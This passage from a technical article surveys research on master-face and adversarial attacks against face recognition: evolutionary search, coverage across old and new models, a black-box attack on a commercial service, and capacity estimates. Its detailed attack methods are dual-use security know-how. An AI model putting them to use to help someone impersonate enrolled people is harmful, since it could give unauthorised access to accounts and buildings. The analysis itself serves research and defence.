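The sum changes only when somebody's distance crosses the threshold. A small change to $z$ usually leaves it exactly the same, so there is no slope for the search to follow. An evolutionary algorithm needs no slope. It tries many candidates, keeps the best and draws new ones near them:

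1. The algorithm draws 22 inputs at random, and StyleGAN turns each of them into a face.
2. The face recognition model embeds the 22 faces and counts how many people in $D$ each one matches.
3. The algorithm shifts its random draws towards the inputs whose faces matched the most people, and starts again.

Shmelkin and colleagues allowed 26,400 counts per run, or 1,200 rounds of 22. Nguyen's group had used CMA-ES, an algorithm whose computation grows with the square of the number of dimensions. Shmelkin and colleagues switched to LM-MA-ES, a related algorithm designed for problems with many dimensions, and added a small neural network called a success predictor. They trained it on up to 5,000 recent candidates to predict which inputs are likely to rank in the best 5%. In each round, the algorithm draws 1,000 inputs instead of 22 and uses the predictor's scores to choose which 22 to test.

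Nguyen and colleagues also score candidates differently from Shmelkin's group, averaging a candidate's similarity to everybody in $D$ instead of counting matches. The average can improve even when no candidate matches anyone, but it also rises when a face moves closer to people it will never match. Counting works well enough at an FMR of 0.001, where an average face already matches about four of the 4,038 people in Shmelkin's search set. At an FMR of 0.00001, most early candidates would match nobody and score zero, so the search would have no way to rank them.

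A more direct method would be to compute positions in the embedding space that match many people, then turn them into pictures. Shmelkin and colleagues tried this on Dlib with a network trained to reconstruct faces from embeddings, but it failed. Dlib's own detector found a face in only two of the nine pictures, and the best picture matched about 2% of people.

### One face, tested on new people

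Shmelkin and colleagues tested whether a master face works on people outside the search by splitting LFW into 4,038 people for the search and 1,711 for the test. They ran each method five times and kept the face that did best on the search group. The table shows what share of the test group that face matched.

| Search method | Dlib | FaceNet | SphereFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 4.73% | 9.94% | 6.78% |
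| CMA-ES | 16.32% | 16.43% | 15.49% |
| LM-MA-ES | 17.97% | 16.96% | 16.96% |
| LM-MA-ES with success predictor | 21.56% | 16.60% | 17.60% |

The best face for Dlib matched 369 of the 1,711 people. The success predictor clearly helped on Dlib but made little difference on the other two models. Coverage of the search group (22.43%, 17.36% and 17.51%, in the same order as the last row) was almost the same as coverage of the new people, so the faces hadn't simply overfitted to the individuals in the search.

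Master faces may still depend on the kind of people and photographs in LFW. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by attacking the same model with different databases enrolled. They counted an attack as successful if the master face matched more people than ordinary faces did. Attacks succeeded in 9 of 12 tests when the enrolled people came from the database used to search for the master face, and in 7 of 24 when they came from another database. The face that matched 34.7% of people in LFW matched nobody in one test set from MOBIO, a collection with more varied poses and lighting. On a third database, IJB-A, it matched 37.5% of people, compared with 10.1% for ordinary faces.

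Nguyen and colleagues also searched for a master face against two models at once. With LFW as the only database, a single face matched 29.7% of people on one model and 27.8% on the other, not far below the 34.7% and 33.3% matched by separate faces. When they paired each model with a different database, the face's results improved on one model but stayed near zero on the other. An attacker who knows that a system uses one of two models can therefore prepare for both, if they can guess what sort of people are enrolled.

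### Nine faces

Most systems allow more than one attempt, so an attacker wants a set of faces that match different people. Shmelkin and colleagues built the set greedily. They searched for the best single face, removed everyone it matched from $D$, and searched again among the remaining people. They stopped at nine because nine well-placed points in Dlib's embedding space covered over 90% of LFW.

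Each new face has to match people the earlier ones missed, so the set spreads over several ages and ethnicities. This greedy method, with the success predictor, covered 64% of LFW on Dlib and 44% on both FaceNet and SphereFace. Dividing everyone into nine clusters and building one face for each covered 51% on Dlib and 40% on the other two.

Friedlander and colleagues then ran the greedy search on three newer models. The table gives their results with the success predictor on all 5,749 people in LFW. The column for the ninth face counts only the people whom no earlier face had matched. The last column gives a coverage ratio, which they do not calculate. It is their coverage divided by the 0.9% that nine ordinary faces would reach at an FMR of 0.001.

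| Model | First face | Added by the ninth face | All nine faces | Coverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dlib | 23.92% | 1.59% | 63.92% | FMR not given |
| FaceNet | 15.85% | 1.58% | 43.82% | 49 |
| SphereFace | 17.17% | 1.97% | 44.15% | 49 |
| MagFace | 1.20% | 0.78% | 8.63% | 10 |
| ElasticFace-Arc | 1.13% | 0.63% | 6.92% | 8 |
| ElasticFace-Cos | 1.20% | 0.54% | 6.40% | 7 |

On each of the older models, one master face accounts for many of the matches. FaceNet's first master face matches about 910 people, and the second adds only a third as many. On the newer models, no face stands out. MagFace's first master face matches about 70 people, and the next eight add nearly as many each. The gap between old and new models is therefore widest for an attacker with a single attempt, who can match 13 times as many people on FaceNet as on MagFace. With nine attempts, the attacker can match five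 times as many.

The newer models are still vulnerable. Nine attempts on MagFace would open the account of about one person in twelve. But all six results somewhat overstate the attacker's success, because the faces were tested on the same people used in the search.

### Does accuracy explain the difference?

In the table, higher accuracy does not consistently go with better protection. The newer models are more accurate on LFW, and nine faces cover five to ten times as many people on the older models as on the newer ones. Among the three older models, however, the order is reversed, and Dlib is both the most accurate and by far the most exposed.

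Dlib's preset threshold could account for this. If it gave an FMR of 0.0015, instead of the other models' 0.001, Dlib's coverage ratio would be about 48, close to the 49 of FaceNet and SphereFace. Its actual FMR could be higher, since an accuracy of 99.38% on LFW's balanced test pairs is compatible with any FMR up to about 0.012. Dlib's LFW result therefore can't be used to rank it above or below the other models.

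Thresholds are less likely to explain the gap between the two older models with a known FMR and the three newer ones. Friedlander and colleagues give the rate of 0.001 only as an approximation, but the real FMR of FaceNet and SphereFace would have to be five to seven times that of the newer models to account for the whole gap. The LFW results also come from different generators, the original StyleGAN for the older models and StyleGAN2 for the newer ones. Friedlander and colleagues adopted StyleGAN2 to get better master faces, so if the change had any effect, it probably helped the attack on the newer models, and the real gap may be slightly larger.

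At the same FMR on LFW, the newer models were considerably harder to attack with master faces. This comparison doesn't show whether their accuracy is the reason, because they also differ from the older models in architecture, loss and training data.

Nguyen and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison because two of their models share an architecture, but one was trained on CASIA-WebFace and the other on the much larger MS-Celeb. They used LFW to search for a master face for each model, then tested it at that model's equal error rate.

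| Training set | Ordinary faces match | Master face matches | Master face relative to ordinary faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASIA-WebFace | 2.3% and 3.3% | 29.9% and 34.7% | 13 and 11 times |
| MS-Celeb | 0.5% and 0.3% | 10.0% and 8.1% | 20 and 27 times |

Each cell gives the results for the two LFW test sets. The model with fewer errors was safer in absolute terms, since its master face matched about a third or a quarter as many people. But the match rate for ordinary faces fell even more, so the advantage of using a master face grew. An operator who knew only that the FMR had fallen from 3.3% to 0.3% would expect an eleven-fold improvement but would get a four-fold one against this attack. Each row depends on a single master face, so a luckier search could change the numbers.

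Nguyen and colleagues also tested an ArcFace model, but it isn't a fair example of a modern angular-margin system because it accepted 12% to 14% of ordinary impostors on LFW at their threshold.

A small experiment on 3D faces is also evidence against the idea that more accurate models are harder to attack. Friedlander and colleagues built nine 3D master faces for each of two 3D recognition models and tested them on 116 people. The master faces matched 46% of people on the model with an equal error rate of 3.6%, and 51% on the model with an equal error rate of 0.9%. The difference is only six people, but if accuracy were what mattered, the master faces should have matched noticeably fewer people on the model with a quarter of the error rate.

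### What happens at each model's equal error rate

The RFW results avoid two weaknesses of the LFW results. Friedlander and colleagues tested on people who weren't used in the search for master faces, and they used the same generator for all six models. But because SphereFace rejected so many genuine RFW pairs at an FMR of 0.001, they set each model's threshold at its equal error rate, so the FMRs no longer matched across models.

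The table shows coverage of the new people for the greedy search with the success predictor. The last two columns are again calculations from these results. Since the coverage ratio cannot exceed 3.3 on the older models, the table adds a measure without a ceiling. This is the number $n$ of ordinary faces that would cover as many people as the nine master faces did. With $C$ for the coverage as a fraction,

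$$n = \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-\text{FMR})} .$$

| Model | FMR | Coverage by nine faces | Coverage ratio | Equivalent number of ordinary faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dlib | 0.04 | 84.76% | 2.8 | 46 |
| FaceNet | 0.04 | 70.04% | 2.3 | about 30 |
| SphereFace | 0.04 | 69.98% | 2.3 | about 30 |
| MagFace | 0.004 | 14.69% | 4.1 | 40 |
| ElasticFace-Arc | 0.003 | 6.22% | 2.3 | 21 |
| ElasticFace-Cos | 0.003 | 6.93% | 2.6 | 24 |

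Master faces have much lower raw coverage on the newer models, but most of the newer models' advantage disappears when master faces are compared with ordinary ones. From FaceNet to ElasticFace-Arc, master-face coverage falls by a factor of 11.3, and the coverage that nine ordinary faces would achieve falls by a factor of 11.5. Without the ceiling, the results are mixed. Nine master faces cover as many people as 40 ordinary ones on MagFace, more than on FaceNet or SphereFace, and somewhat fewer on the two ElasticFace models. The difference is clearer on LFW, where the same calculation gives about 580 ordinary faces for FaceNet and SphereFace and between 66 and 90 for the newer models.

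The results on the two datasets seem to disagree, probably in large part because of the thresholds. A master face loses its advantage over ordinary faces as the threshold loosens, because ordinary faces begin to match many people too. On RFW, the older models had an FMR ten times as high as the newer ones, so the attack had less room to show an advantage on them. If all six models had run at an FMR of 0.003, the older ones would probably have had higher ratios. The RFW results therefore don't establish that old and new models are equally exposed. RFW and the newer models' training set also both draw their photographs from MS-Celeb-1M, which may have lowered the newer models' error rates on RFW.

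On RFW, all three older models had an EER of about 0.04, so the preset threshold was no longer a factor, but Dlib was still the most vulnerable. Even if rounding hid a difference in EER, with Dlib at 0.045 and FaceNet at 0.035, nine master faces would still match as many people as 41 ordinary ones on Dlib and 34 on FaceNet. Dlib's greater accuracy on LFW evidently gave it no protection from this attack.

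### Attacks on current models

Later work has partly moved on from these six models. In 2023, *Generalized Attacks on Face Verification Systems* still used FaceNet for its comparison with the older attack, but in 2026 Paik and colleagues attacked current open models and Amazon's commercial face comparison service. They also dropped two of the assumptions that made the earlier attacks easy. Their attacker has no access to the target's weights and searches using data from people other than those under attack.

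Terhörst and colleagues found that master faces do little better than ordinary ones on models they weren't made for, so the attacker needs some access to the target model. Paik and colleagues observe that many companies build their face login on a commercial service, and that the provider's customer list often reveals which one. Anyone can then buy access to the same service and use it to measure how similar two photographs are.

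The attack recovers the geometry of the embedding space from these scores. Suppose the attacker submits every pair from a few hundred photographs and arranges the cosine similarities in a matrix $S$. If the columns of $A$ are the unknown embeddings, then $S = A^{T}A$. The attacker can use standard linear algebra to find a matrix $L$ with $S = L^{T}L$, and any such $L$ equals $RA$ for some rotation $R$ (possibly with a reflection). The attacker never learns $R$ but doesn't need it, because rotating every embedding together leaves all distances unchanged. A point close to many rotated embeddings therefore corresponds to a point close to the same people in the original space.

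The attacker takes these rotated embeddings for about 93,000 people from a public dataset and looks for the points that cover the most people. A clustering algorithm proposes ten times as many candidates as needed, and a greedy algorithm selects the best. The last step is to turn the points into pictures, which Shmelkin and colleagues had failed to do on Dlib. Paik and colleagues estimate where each point would lie in the embedding space of a surrogate model, then use a network that converts that model's embeddings into faces. On the open models, they then refine each picture by making small changes and keeping those that bring it closer to the intended point.

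The table shows results for ten attempts at an FMR of 0.0001, with 10,572 people from CASIA-WebFace as victims. The two accuracy columns give the share of genuine pairs that each model accepts at the same threshold on AgeDB-30, which has large age differences, and CFP-FP, which compares frontal with profile views.

| Model | AgeDB-30 | CFP-FP | Ten ordinary faces match | Ten master faces match | Multiple |
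|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ElasticFace | 95.9% | 95.3% | 0.111% | 0.788% | 7.1 |
| ArcFace | 94.8% | 97.9% | 0.096% | 0.794% | 8.3 |
| AdaFace | 95.5% | 98.2% | 0.116% | 0.686% | 5.9 |
| Amazon | 95.6% | 98.4% | 0.111% | 0.328% | 3.0 |

All four models accept about 99.7% of genuine LFW pairs at this threshold, but their multiples range from 3 to 8. Accuracy on the harder tests doesn't predict the order well either. ArcFace, which has the highest multiple, does worse than ElasticFace on AgeDB-30 but better on CFP-FP. AdaFace, a newer angular-margin model, resisted the attack better than ArcFace at ten and thirty attempts, at every FMR and on both sets of victims. But these two models differ in architecture and training data as well as in loss.

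Amazon's low multiple may be due more to a weaker attack than to a stronger model. To keep the cost near $100, Paik and colleagues used half as many reference photographs as for the open models and didn't refine the pictures. They also had to estimate the cosine similarities, because Amazon returns a confidence score and doesn't publish its formula.

On LFW at an FMR of 0.001, the ten faces Paik and colleagues used against ElasticFace matched 4.7% of the victims' photographs, while nine of Friedlander and colleagues' faces had covered 6.4% to 6.9% of people. Friedlander and colleagues had access to the model and searched using the same people they attacked. The newer attack had neither advantage and still reached about 70% of their coverage. The low coverage found for newer models in 2022 may therefore partly reflect the limits of the search used then, and better attacks could raise it.

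These rates are small for a phone with one owner, but they matter more for a door or gate that accepts anyone on a list. If matches are independent, an attacker using ten ordinary faces against Amazon's model, at the threshold in the table, would get into a building with 100 enrolled people about 10% of the time. With ten master faces, the attacker would get in about 28% of the time.

Paik and colleagues suggest that commercial providers could add random noise to the similarity scores they return, which would make the attacker's reconstruction of the embedding space less accurate and the attack harder. The noise would not protect a system built on an open model, because the attacker can compute that model's embeddings exactly.

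## Why some embedding spaces are easy to cover with a few faces

At a false match rate (FMR) of about 0.001, nine master faces matched 44% of the people in LFW on FaceNet but less than 9% on MagFace. Models with the same FMR can differ this much because a master face works only if false matches are concentrated around certain faces. FMR is an average over pairs of different people, so it doesn't measure whether false matches are concentrated or spread evenly.

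### An evenly filled sphere has no master faces

Suppose people's embeddings lay evenly over the whole sphere, and the system accepted any two embeddings within an angle $\theta$ of each other. Boddeti, Sreekumar and Ross (2023), in *On the Biometric Capacity of Generative Face Models*, give the formula for the area within a given angle of a point. As a share of a sphere in $d$ dimensions, it is

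$$p_d(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\, I_{\sin^2\theta}\!\left(\tfrac{d-1}{2}, \tfrac{1}{2}\right), \qquad \theta \le 90^\circ .$$

Here $I$ is the regularised incomplete beta function, which ranges from 0 to 1. In three dimensions the formula reduces to $(1-\cos\theta)/2$, which gives half the sphere at 90 degrees.

A sphere looks the same from every point, so if embeddings were spread evenly over it, every face would match the same share of people, $p_d(\theta)$, and that share would be the FMR. Nine faces could then match at most nine times the FMR, or 0.9% of people at an FMR of 0.001, whichever nine an attacker chose.

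This limit doesn't depend on the dimension. For an FMR of 0.001, the angle $\theta$ would be 3.6 degrees in 3 dimensions, 46 degrees in 16, 74 degrees in 128 and 82 degrees in 512. Once the operator has set the threshold to give that FMR, nine faces cover at most 0.9% in every case.

Luck can slightly raise a face's coverage of a finite test set. One of Shmelkin and colleagues' searches tried 26,400 candidate faces. If embeddings were spread evenly over a sphere, the best of that many random faces would match about 18 of LFW's 5,749 people, or 0.3%, but only 0.1% of new people. FaceNet's best master face matched 16.6% of people not used in the search, so luck can't explain its coverage. Coverage that far above the FMR means that people's embeddings cluster in some parts of the space.

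### A crowd whose members don't match each other

Most pairs of people matched by FaceNet's first master face do not match each other. Terhörst and colleagues doubt that crowding is much of a weakness, because people who cluster around one point might already match each other, which would give the system a visibly high FMR. FaceNet's first master face matched 15.85% of LFW. If all those people matched each other, they alone would produce an FMR of about 2.5% ($0.1585^2$). The actual FMR was about 0.1%, so at most one pair in 25 within that group can match.

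Averages show how this is possible. Let $x_1, \dots, x_N$ be the embeddings of $N$ people, each of length one, and let $\bar{x}$ be their mean. The average cosine over all pairs is

$$\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j} x_i \cdot x_j = \|\bar{x}\|^2 ,$$

while the average cosine between these people and the point on the sphere in the direction of $\bar{x}$ is $\|\bar{x}\|$. If strangers have an average cosine of 0.09, their average cosine with the central point is 0.30.

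That difference is large enough to matter at real thresholds. For the newer models that Terhörst and colleagues tested, an FMR of 0.001 corresponds to a Euclidean distance of about 1.18, or a cosine of 0.30. In the example, a typical person's distance from the centre would be right at that threshold, even if hardly any two people were close enough to match each other. If embeddings were spread evenly over the sphere, their mean would be zero and there would be no such centre.

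Nguyen and colleagues' search scores each candidate by its average similarity to everyone enrolled. If similarity is measured by cosine, the highest-scoring embedding possible is exactly the central point. Embeddings can also cluster around the mean of one group of people, and a master face then has to resemble that group.

### Lambs, wolves and old men

Biometrics researchers have long known that some people are involved in more false matches than others. In 1998, Doddington and colleagues sorted the users of speaker recognition systems into four classes. Sheep match themselves well and others poorly, goats are hard to match, lambs are easy to impersonate, and wolves are good at impersonating lambs.

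In an embedding space, a sheep's photographs form a tight cluster away from everyone else's, while a goat's are scattered. Lambs are in crowded regions. A wolf is a face close enough to many lambs to match them, and a master face is an artificial wolf. Because distance is the same in both directions, an ordinary user whose face is close enough to match many others is both a lamb and a wolf. Shmelkin and colleagues report anecdotally that the same faces recur among a system's false matches.

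Face embeddings cluster by demographic group to some extent. Nguyen and colleagues reduced the embeddings of several models to two-dimensional maps and estimated the density of each area. People under 30 and people over 60 occupied separate areas, with the ages in between scattered across both, and men and women were partly separate. The master faces found by the search tended to lie in dense areas near the edge of a cluster, where they could match a more varied set of people. Reducing hundreds of dimensions to two can distort densities, so the maps are only suggestive.

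Many of the master faces for LFW look old. Shmelkin and colleagues point out that white men over 60 are the third most common group in LFW. Younger white men are more common but vary more, so a single old face can match a larger share of its group. The search also produced few female faces, and only 22% of the faces in LFW are female.

This explanation depends on who is enrolled, but Nguyen and colleagues' results suggest that the model matters more, at least for age. The table shows the master face from each of their five searches that used a single model and a single database.

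| Model (training set) | Database searched | Master face |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-ResNet-v2 (CASIA-WebFace) | LFW | old man |
| DR-GAN (CASIA-WebFace and Multi-PIE) | LFW | old man |
| DR-GAN (CASIA-WebFace and Multi-PIE) | MOBIO | old man |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 (MS-Celeb) | LFW | boy |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 (MS-Celeb) | MOBIO | boy |

MOBIO contains no children, yet the search on it with the MS-Celeb model produced a boy's face. On LFW, changing only the training set changed the result from an old man's face to a boy's. If the low variety among LFW's old men fully explained the results, both models should have produced an old man's face.

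Nguyen and colleagues attribute the pattern to gaps in the training data. Most people in the training sets are between 21 and 40, so a network is trained on few examples that would help it tell one child or one old person from another, and it may place their faces close together. It is unclear why one network does this with old people and another with young people, since both training sets contain few of either.

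The master faces did match the majority sex of the enrolled people. All eight master faces in the main experiments were male, and women make up less than a quarter of both databases. When Nguyen and colleagues searched only the women in MOBIO, both models they tried produced female master faces.

### Covering the space with points instead of pictures

An attacker's images may miss crowded regions of the embedding space. Friedlander and colleagues measured the crowding directly, without requiring a master face to be an image. They divided the embeddings into nine clusters with K-means, a standard algorithm, and counted how many people lay within the threshold of at least one cluster's centre. The table compares these centres with nine generated faces. For RFW, the last column covers the people used in the search.

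| Model | Test set | Nine centres | Nine generated faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dlib | LFW | 91.63% | 63.92% |
| Dlib | RFW | 99.24% | 84.16% |
| ElasticFace-Arc | RFW | 22.96% | 13.24% |
| Kim and colleagues' 3D model | Texas 3D | 91.38% | 45.69% |
| FR3DNet (3D) | Texas 3D | 64.66% | 50.86% |

In all five rows, the embedding space is easier to cover than the results for the images suggest. The gap was far wider for the pictures Shmelkin and colleagues decoded from the Dlib centres. The best of these pictures matched only about 2% of people.

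Some of the centres may be embeddings that no photograph can produce. K-means averages the embeddings in a cluster, and the average of vectors that point in different directions is shorter than the vectors themselves. Dlib compares embeddings by straight-line distance, so a shortened vector can be within the threshold of more people than any real face would be. The 91.63% is therefore an optimistic target for an attacker. Models that use cosine distance ignore length, but they too may never produce an embedding in exactly the same direction as a centre.

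The two 3D models show that the space easiest to cover with points is not always the easiest to attack with faces. The centres covered far more people on Kim and colleagues' model than on FR3DNet, while the generated faces covered slightly fewer. The difference in coverage by the generated faces is small for a test of only 116 people, but they clearly did not reproduce the large gap seen with the centres.

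On RFW, the FMR was about 0.04 for Dlib and 0.003 for ElasticFace-Arc. If embeddings were spread evenly over a sphere, nine points could cover up to 36% of people at Dlib's FMR and 2.7% at ElasticFace-Arc's. The nine centres covered as many people as about 120 ordinary faces would on Dlib and about 87 on ElasticFace-Arc, and rounding in the FMRs could account for much of the difference between those two numbers. So most of the fourfold difference in raw coverage comes from how often each model falsely matches strangers, and much less from how unevenly those matches are distributed.

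### How many people fit in an embedding space

Terhörst and colleagues approached the question from the other end. They asked how well the best possible master face could do if a model separated everyone perfectly. They represent each person by a single point on the sphere, and two points match if their Euclidean distance is at most $r$. Their analysis compares two numbers:

- The face capacity $N$ is the largest number of people who fit on the sphere without any two matching.
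- The maximum coverage $\overline{N}$ is the largest number of people who can all match one master face without matching each other.

The ratio $\overline{N}/N$ is the largest share of a full sphere that one master face could match. To find the capacity, Terhörst and colleagues spread $n$ points over the sphere by minimising the sum of $1/\text{distance}$ over all pairs, which pushes the points apart. They then raised $n$ until the nearest neighbours came within $r$. To estimate the coverage, they tried to place as many people as possible at distance $r$ from the master face while keeping them more than $r$ apart.

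These calculations become too expensive in high dimensions, so they solved them only for 3 to 10 dimensions, with $r$ between 0.65 and 1.35. They then fitted curves to the results and extended the curves to 128 and 512 dimensions. The fitted capacity is

$$N(r,d) = \exp\big[\,d\,(0.993 - 0.436\,r) + 3.701 - 3.706\,r\,\big] ,$$

which grows exponentially with $d$, whereas the fitted coverage grows only with $d^3$. The table gives the values of both formulas at $r = 1.18$. The last column uses $p_d(\theta)$ to give the FMR that an evenly filled sphere would have at the same distance.

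| Dimensions | Capacity | Maximum coverage | Ratio | FMR on an even sphere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 61 | 39 | 64% | 0.18 |
| 128 | $2 \times 10^{26}$ | 70,000 | practically 0 | 0.0002 |
| 512 | $10^{106}$ | 4.5 million | practically 0 | $10^{-12}$ |

Terhörst and colleagues conclude that, if separation were perfect, only spaces with fewer than about 10 dimensions would allow effective master faces. They warn that the capacity formula might be far from the true values and recommend it only for a rough idea of the magnitude. One of their eight fitted dimensions was an outlier, and they chose a straight line for part of the fit because the data showed no clear pattern.

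The formula can be very inaccurate even within the solved range. In three dimensions at $r = 1.18$, it gives a capacity of about 2, but the true capacity is at least 6 because the six corners of an octahedron are all at least 1.41 apart.

A more serious limitation is that the threshold stays fixed while the dimension grows. As the last column shows, ordinary false matches then disappear along with the master faces. The real models had an FMR of 0.001 at this distance, a billion times the rate for embeddings spread evenly over a sphere in 512 dimensions. They are so far from this ideal case that we can infer little about them from its near-zero ratio. An operator with an ideal model would also probably loosen the threshold to reject fewer genuine users, which would bring back some false matches.

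Other estimates of capacity are much lower because they allow for the variation in each person's photographs. *On the Capacity of Face Representation* (2017) models faces as filling only a low-dimensional part of the space. At an FMR of 1%, it puts the upper limit at 27,000 people for a 128-dimensional FaceNet and 84,000 for a 512-dimensional SphereFace. The formula above gives more than $10^{24}$ for 128 dimensions at a comparable threshold.

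Boddeti and colleagues estimated how many different people an image generator can produce, which limits the variety of faces available to an attacker. They divided the area that the generator's faces cover on the sphere by the area that one person's faces cover, after widening both by an angle that depends on the threshold. With ArcFace embeddings and an FMR of 0.001, they estimated upper limits of 1.43 million people for the generator StyleGAN3 and 11,900 for the generator DCFace. At an FMR of 0.1, the limit for StyleGAN3 fell to 562.

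An embedding space has room for far fewer people if the model must never make a mistake. *On the Capacity of Distinguishable Synthetic Identity Generation under Face Verification* (2026) considers people whose photographs fill a cap of the sphere, meaning every direction within an angle $\rho$ of a centre. The closest photographs of two people must be too far apart to match, so the centres must be at least $\theta + 2\rho$ apart, where $\theta$ is the match threshold. With a threshold of 72 degrees (roughly $r = 1.18$) and photographs up to 15 degrees from their centre, the centres must be at least 102 degrees apart.

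Very few directions can all be at least 102 degrees apart. If $N$ vectors of length one have pairwise cosines of at most $-\varepsilon$, the squared length of their sum is at most $N - N(N-1)\varepsilon$. A squared length can't be negative, so $N \le 1 + 1/\varepsilon$. The cosine of 102 degrees is about −0.21, so at most five people fit, however many dimensions the space has. Requiring this much separation is extremely strict, since two people's photographs rarely vary towards each other by the full amount. But the result shows how much the enormous capacities depend on treating a person as a single point.

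### Why newer models resisted the published master faces

Terhörst and colleagues also tested six newer models, including ArcFace, MagFace and both versions of ElasticFace, against the master faces that Nguyen's and Shmelkin's groups had published. At an FMR of 0.001, identity-coverage was at most 0.31% on any model or dataset. The master faces' similarity scores looked like those of ordinary impostors.

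Even 0.31% may be too high. It comes from ElasticFace-Arc on Adience, where the same faces had an identity-coverage of only 0.19% at the looser FMR of 0.01. A stricter threshold can't add matches, and the other five models' Adience results have the same inconsistency, so the table probably contains an error. The highest value elsewhere is 0.20%.

Friedlander and colleagues' nine faces covered 6% to 9% of LFW on three of the same models. The two results are compatible because Terhörst and colleagues tested whether faces built for older models transferred to newer ones, while Friedlander and colleagues ran a new search against each newer model. The 6% to 9% is a total for nine faces, so the next table gives both results per face for LFW at an FMR of about 0.001.

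| Model | Faces Shmelkin's group built for older models | Faces built for this model |
|---|---|---|
| MagFace | 0.05% | at least 0.96% |
| ElasticFace-Arc | 0.07% | at least 0.77% |
| ElasticFace-Cos | 0.07% | at least 0.71% |

The last column is the total coverage divided by nine. This is a minimum for the average coverage per face, because the total counts each person only once, even if several faces match them. An ordinary face would match about 0.1% of people. Searching against the right model therefore makes a face at least ten times as effective as an old master face. The newer models still have crowded regions, but the old master faces fall outside them.

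Terhörst and colleagues suggest that future systems may become less vulnerable as models get better at telling people apart. Their transfer experiment can't test this, because it shows only that attacks made for older models fail on newer ones. Friedlander and colleagues found lower coverage with direct searches, which is better evidence for the prediction.

### Does a higher dimension protect a model?

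The number of dimensions in an embedding can't explain why nine master faces covered about five times as many people on FaceNet and SphereFace as on MagFace, because all three models have 512. It may not explain Dlib's higher coverage either, although Friedlander and colleagues gave it as a reason. Dlib's embedding has 128 dimensions, while those of the other five models have 512.

The number of coordinates in an embedding is also a poor guide to how many dimensions the faces actually use. Two numbers are enough to locate any point on a crumpled sheet of paper, even though the sheet sits in a three-dimensional room. *On the Intrinsic Dimensionality of Image Representations* (Gong, Boddeti and Jain, 2018) estimated this smaller number, the intrinsic dimension, for three face models. The method is based on counting a face's neighbours within a given distance. In $m$ dimensions, doubling a small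 distance multiplies that count by about $2^m$. Gong and colleagues measured distances along chains of neighbouring faces, to follow the folds of the sheet, and looked for the $m$-dimensional sphere with the most similar distribution of distances.

| Model | Embedding dimension | Intrinsic dimension on LFW | Intrinsic dimension on IJB-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 128 | 10 | 11 |
| FaceNet | 512 | 10 | 12 |
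| SphereFace | 512 | 10 | 16 |

The two versions of FaceNet have nearly the same intrinsic dimension, although one embedding has 128 dimensions and the other has 512. The estimates ranged from 9 to 18 depending on the number of neighbours used in the calculation, and two other methods gave values from 5 to 14. All of these estimates are far below 128.

Gong and colleagues then compressed the embeddings to test how much information this lost. At an FMR of 0.001, SphereFace accepted 96.74% of genuine LFW pairs with all 512 dimensions and 96.80% after linear compression to 128. A neural network trained to preserve distances between embeddings kept the rate at 95.95% with 16 dimensions and 92.33% with 10. Linear compression to 10 dimensions reduced the rate to 16.04%, which is consistent with the embeddings lying on a low-dimensional surface with many folds.

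A different calculation gives a higher number, about 100 dimensions. That is how many an evenly filled sphere would need to have the same FMRs as Terhörst and colleagues' newer models at their thresholds. This figure describes how widely the similarities between strangers vary, while the intrinsic dimension describes how many directions lead from one face to its neighbours. Neither measures crowding, since faces could be spread evenly over a sphere with 10 dimensions or crowded into one region of a sphere with 512.

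Some evidence favours longer embeddings. When Gong and colleagues trained networks to produce short embeddings from the start, accuracy fell considerably, so spare dimensions may make training easier. But they didn't measure Dlib or attack any of the models. Attacking the 128- and 512-dimensional versions of FaceNet at the same FMR would test the effect of dimension more directly, since both learned from the same photographs.

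## Small image changes: does a more accurate model resist them better?

A master face works only where many people's embeddings cluster together. An attacker who can edit pixels doesn't need that clustering, because a barely visible change can move an image's embedding past the match threshold for one chosen person.

Researchers first studied whether accuracy protects against such changes using networks that name objects. Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016), in *Are Accuracy and Robustness Correlated?*, attacked eight classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The networks' error rates ranged from 25% to 43%, and the more accurate ones generally needed larger changes before they gave a wrong name. To make the networks misname a photograph of a tiger shark, one attack changed pixel values by at most 1 level out of 255 on a less accurate network and by up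 to 9 on the most accurate one. But according to Yang and colleagues, robustness tests on ImageNet have also found a trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

### How a gradient attack moves an embedding

The attacker starts with an image $x$, a reference photograph $x^r$ and the weights of the network $f$. Backpropagation, the method that computes during training how each weight affects the loss, can also compute how each pixel value affects the squared distance $D_f$ between the two embeddings:

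$$\nabla_x D_f(x, x^r) = 2\,J(x)^{T}\big(f(x)-f(x^r)\big) ,$$

where $J(x)$ is the table of rates at which each number in the embedding changes with each pixel value. In a dodging attack, the attacker repeats the step

$$x_{t+1} = \text{clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big[\,x_t + \alpha\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x D_f(x_t, x^r)\big)\big] .$$

1. The attacker computes the gradient at the current image.
2. Every pixel value moves by $\alpha$, up or down, in whichever direction increases the distance.
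3. Any value that is now more than $\epsilon$ from the original goes back to that limit.

An impersonation attack subtracts the step instead of adding it. Yang and colleagues used 20 steps of size $1.5\epsilon/20$. With a limit of 8 levels, each step moves a pixel value by 0.6 levels. Several small steps work better than a single large one because the gradient is accurate only near the image where the attacker computed it.

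The attack is powerful because it changes so many values at once. A colour image of 112 by 112 pixels has 37,632 values. Suppose that changing any one of them by one level shifts the squared distance by only 0.00001. Changing all of them by one level, each in the right direction, would shift it by about 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 4.

Another attack, named C&W after Carlini and Wagner, searches for the smallest change that works. In Yang and colleagues' version for dodging, it solves

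$$\min_{x'} \; \|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\,\max\big(\delta - D_f(x',x^r),\, 0\big) ,$$

where $\delta$ is the threshold on the squared distance and $c$ balances the two terms. The second term is a penalty that lasts only while the system still recognises the face. Once the distance passes the threshold, the attack works only on making the change smaller.

The original C&W attack used a classifier's scores for each class. A face recognition system has no score for the victim, who was probably not in the training set, so the attack must use a reference photograph of the victim instead of a class label. An altered image may therefore match one photograph of the victim but not another. The operator can also make impersonation harder after training by choosing a stricter threshold, whereas an ordinary classifier picks the class with the highest score.

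### Why accuracy need not help

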